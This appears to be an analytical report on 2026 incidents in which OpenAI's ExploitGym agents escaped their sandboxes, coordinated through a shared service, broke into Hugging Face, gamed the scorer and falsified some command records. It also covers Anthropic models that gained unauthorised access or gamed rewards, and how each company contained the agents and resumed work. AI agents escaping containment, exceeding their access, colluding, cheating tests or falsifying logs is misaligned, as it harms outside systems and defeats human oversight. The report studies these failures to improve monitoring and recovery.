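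For the address migration, useful intermediate controls would include permission to write only to the new table, a limit of 1,000 emails until somebody has checked them, and a 24-hour delay before any deletion takes effect. The delay is probably the most valuable because it lengthens the grace period from seconds to a day. However, a customer who asks the company to erase personal data would also have to wait.

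Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can do about a failure depends on how a company deploys the agent as well as on the model. The incidents make this plausible, but they are not a controlled comparison. To test it, researchers would have to give the same model the same task under different controls, as Wang and colleagues propose.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI ran the test, called ExploitGym, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on sandboxes to separate the agents from the internet and from one another.

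The agents exchanged messages through their ordinary access to a shared software service. They exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

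In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the shared service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices disallowed access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym, but those on call advise that nobody needs to stop the test |
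| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the service unavailable; staff find that agents have administrator access, take the service offline and revoke their credentials |
| 6 July | A rebuilt service comes online |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's staff to begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
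| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about unusual activity inside OpenAI. OpenAI staff linked this activity to the attack when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of them.

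Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but this is too mild given what its staff knew at the time. The monitoring tool worked on both 27 June and 5 July. On the first date, staff already knew that agents in the test were exchanging messages and probing the network, and on the second they knew that agents had taken over a service.

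The most harmful decision was to resume on 7 July. A sound resumption starts with confirming that the condition that caused the failure has ended, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the messages. Staff had blocked the known routes through the service and removed its shared credential, but the agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

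Correcting an AI agent differs from repairing a vehicle because an agent that still has the same goal may try another route after one is closed. Tightening a loose connector does not lead the vehicle to fail in a different way. Even a correction that completely closes one of an agent's routes can therefore prevent very little.

#### Containing the agents

On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents used for messages, blocked ExploitGym and cut off outside network access. They also began to rebuild the affected computers. Withdrawing the original credentials had not been enough. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

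Stopping every copy of the models also took time, because an organisation must know everywhere an agent runs to halt it completely. By 23 July, staff reported having shut down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they found one more version running.

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has tightened isolation, with separate controls on the sandbox and the wider network, so that one flaw should no longer open a path to the internet. It now also monitors models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, during training and evaluations. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on agents that help staff write code.

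OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a default response that would automatically end an evaluation if nobody answers.

The best part of this plan is that staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. An hour would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. At PocketOS, an hour would have been far too slow, so actions such as deletion still need an automatic block.

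OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made that assessment. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, and nobody stopped the test after the alert in June.

#### Impossible tasks

The test itself was part of the cause, because agents looked for a way to cheat when they could not solve a task legitimately. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

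OpenAI and METR describe the cheating differently. According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers within hours, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, which they wrongly believed would reject answers obtained by cheating. The difference affects prevention, because hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the motive METR describes.

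METR and OpenAI also differ on whether agents succeeded in falsifying records. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found small falsifications in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both could be correct if the monitors use different records from the ones that were falsified. Either way, a recovery team should work from logs that the agent cannot alter.

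#### What outsiders checked

METR's investigation supports the account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report.

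Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts it read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned corrections. OpenAI's own statements are therefore the main source for who saw each alert, why staff let the test continue and what they shut down. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

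### Three ways of resuming

Before the attack, OpenAI had already paused internal access to another model, the long-running one, after it had repeatedly worked around its restrictions, including in the contest. Staff turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to review.

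OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, so it restored limited access. The post gives no numbers. Even if 20 replays had produced no serious misses, the rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and the replays would cover only known kinds of failure. OpenAI also notes that a model may not repeat the same action in a replay.

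The post appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It reported no serious circumvention since the model's return several weeks earlier. That may be true of the model's monitored use, but OpenAI did not have the same monitoring on ExploitGym, where it was needed most.

Models from Anthropic, another AI developer, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three evaluations by an outside company, and another Anthropic model took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Anthropic then resumed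 the work in stages.

Before restarting its internal evaluations, Anthropic added a program that detects an attempt to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The program acts before a person does, which suits the speed of the agents. Outside evaluators had to agree to new practices, such as checking that the sandbox is closed and that each task has a solution. By 31 August, internal and outside evaluations had resumed, along with most of the training. Some high-risk training environments were still waiting for manual review, and others for a better version of the blocking program.

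In February, after a model began to game its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. It also changed the training environments, because the model would probably have learned the same behaviour again otherwise. This kind of rollback is unusually clean because it undoes what the model has learned, but it can't undo anything the model has already done outside the company.

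Anthropic's human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including one with a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.

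*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI set its strictest security requirements for cybersecurity work and for work with Astra, its next family of models. After the two weeks, a significant number of projects remained paused until staff could move them, starting with safety research, to environments that met those requirements.

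| Case | What stopped | Condition for resuming | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal access | New safeguards that passed a replay of earlier failures | Access remained limited and monitored |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training | Blocking software, stronger isolation and rules for outside evaluators | Some high-risk training |
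| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training, and Astra work below the new security standard | Secure environments for each project | Many Astra projects |

Anthropic's approach seems the most sensible of the three because the company brought back different kinds of work at different times and named what was still waiting. OpenAI's August approach is similar. The replay test is also useful, but it would be better as one condition among several.

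Reports of a "pause" can leave it unclear how much work continued. Nolan (2026) says Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic says it paused training only in the higher-risk environments. Neither company has published enough detail to calculate what share of its training stopped.

OpenAI restarted work in August 2026 but paused again in September, so its recovery was not complete in August. Outsiders have largely had to trust these companies' accounts of what they stopped, what they restarted and how well the new safeguards work. Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review with METR. Such a review would be more useful if it also covered the decision to resume and if the reviewers could see records of which training runs and evaluations were active each day.
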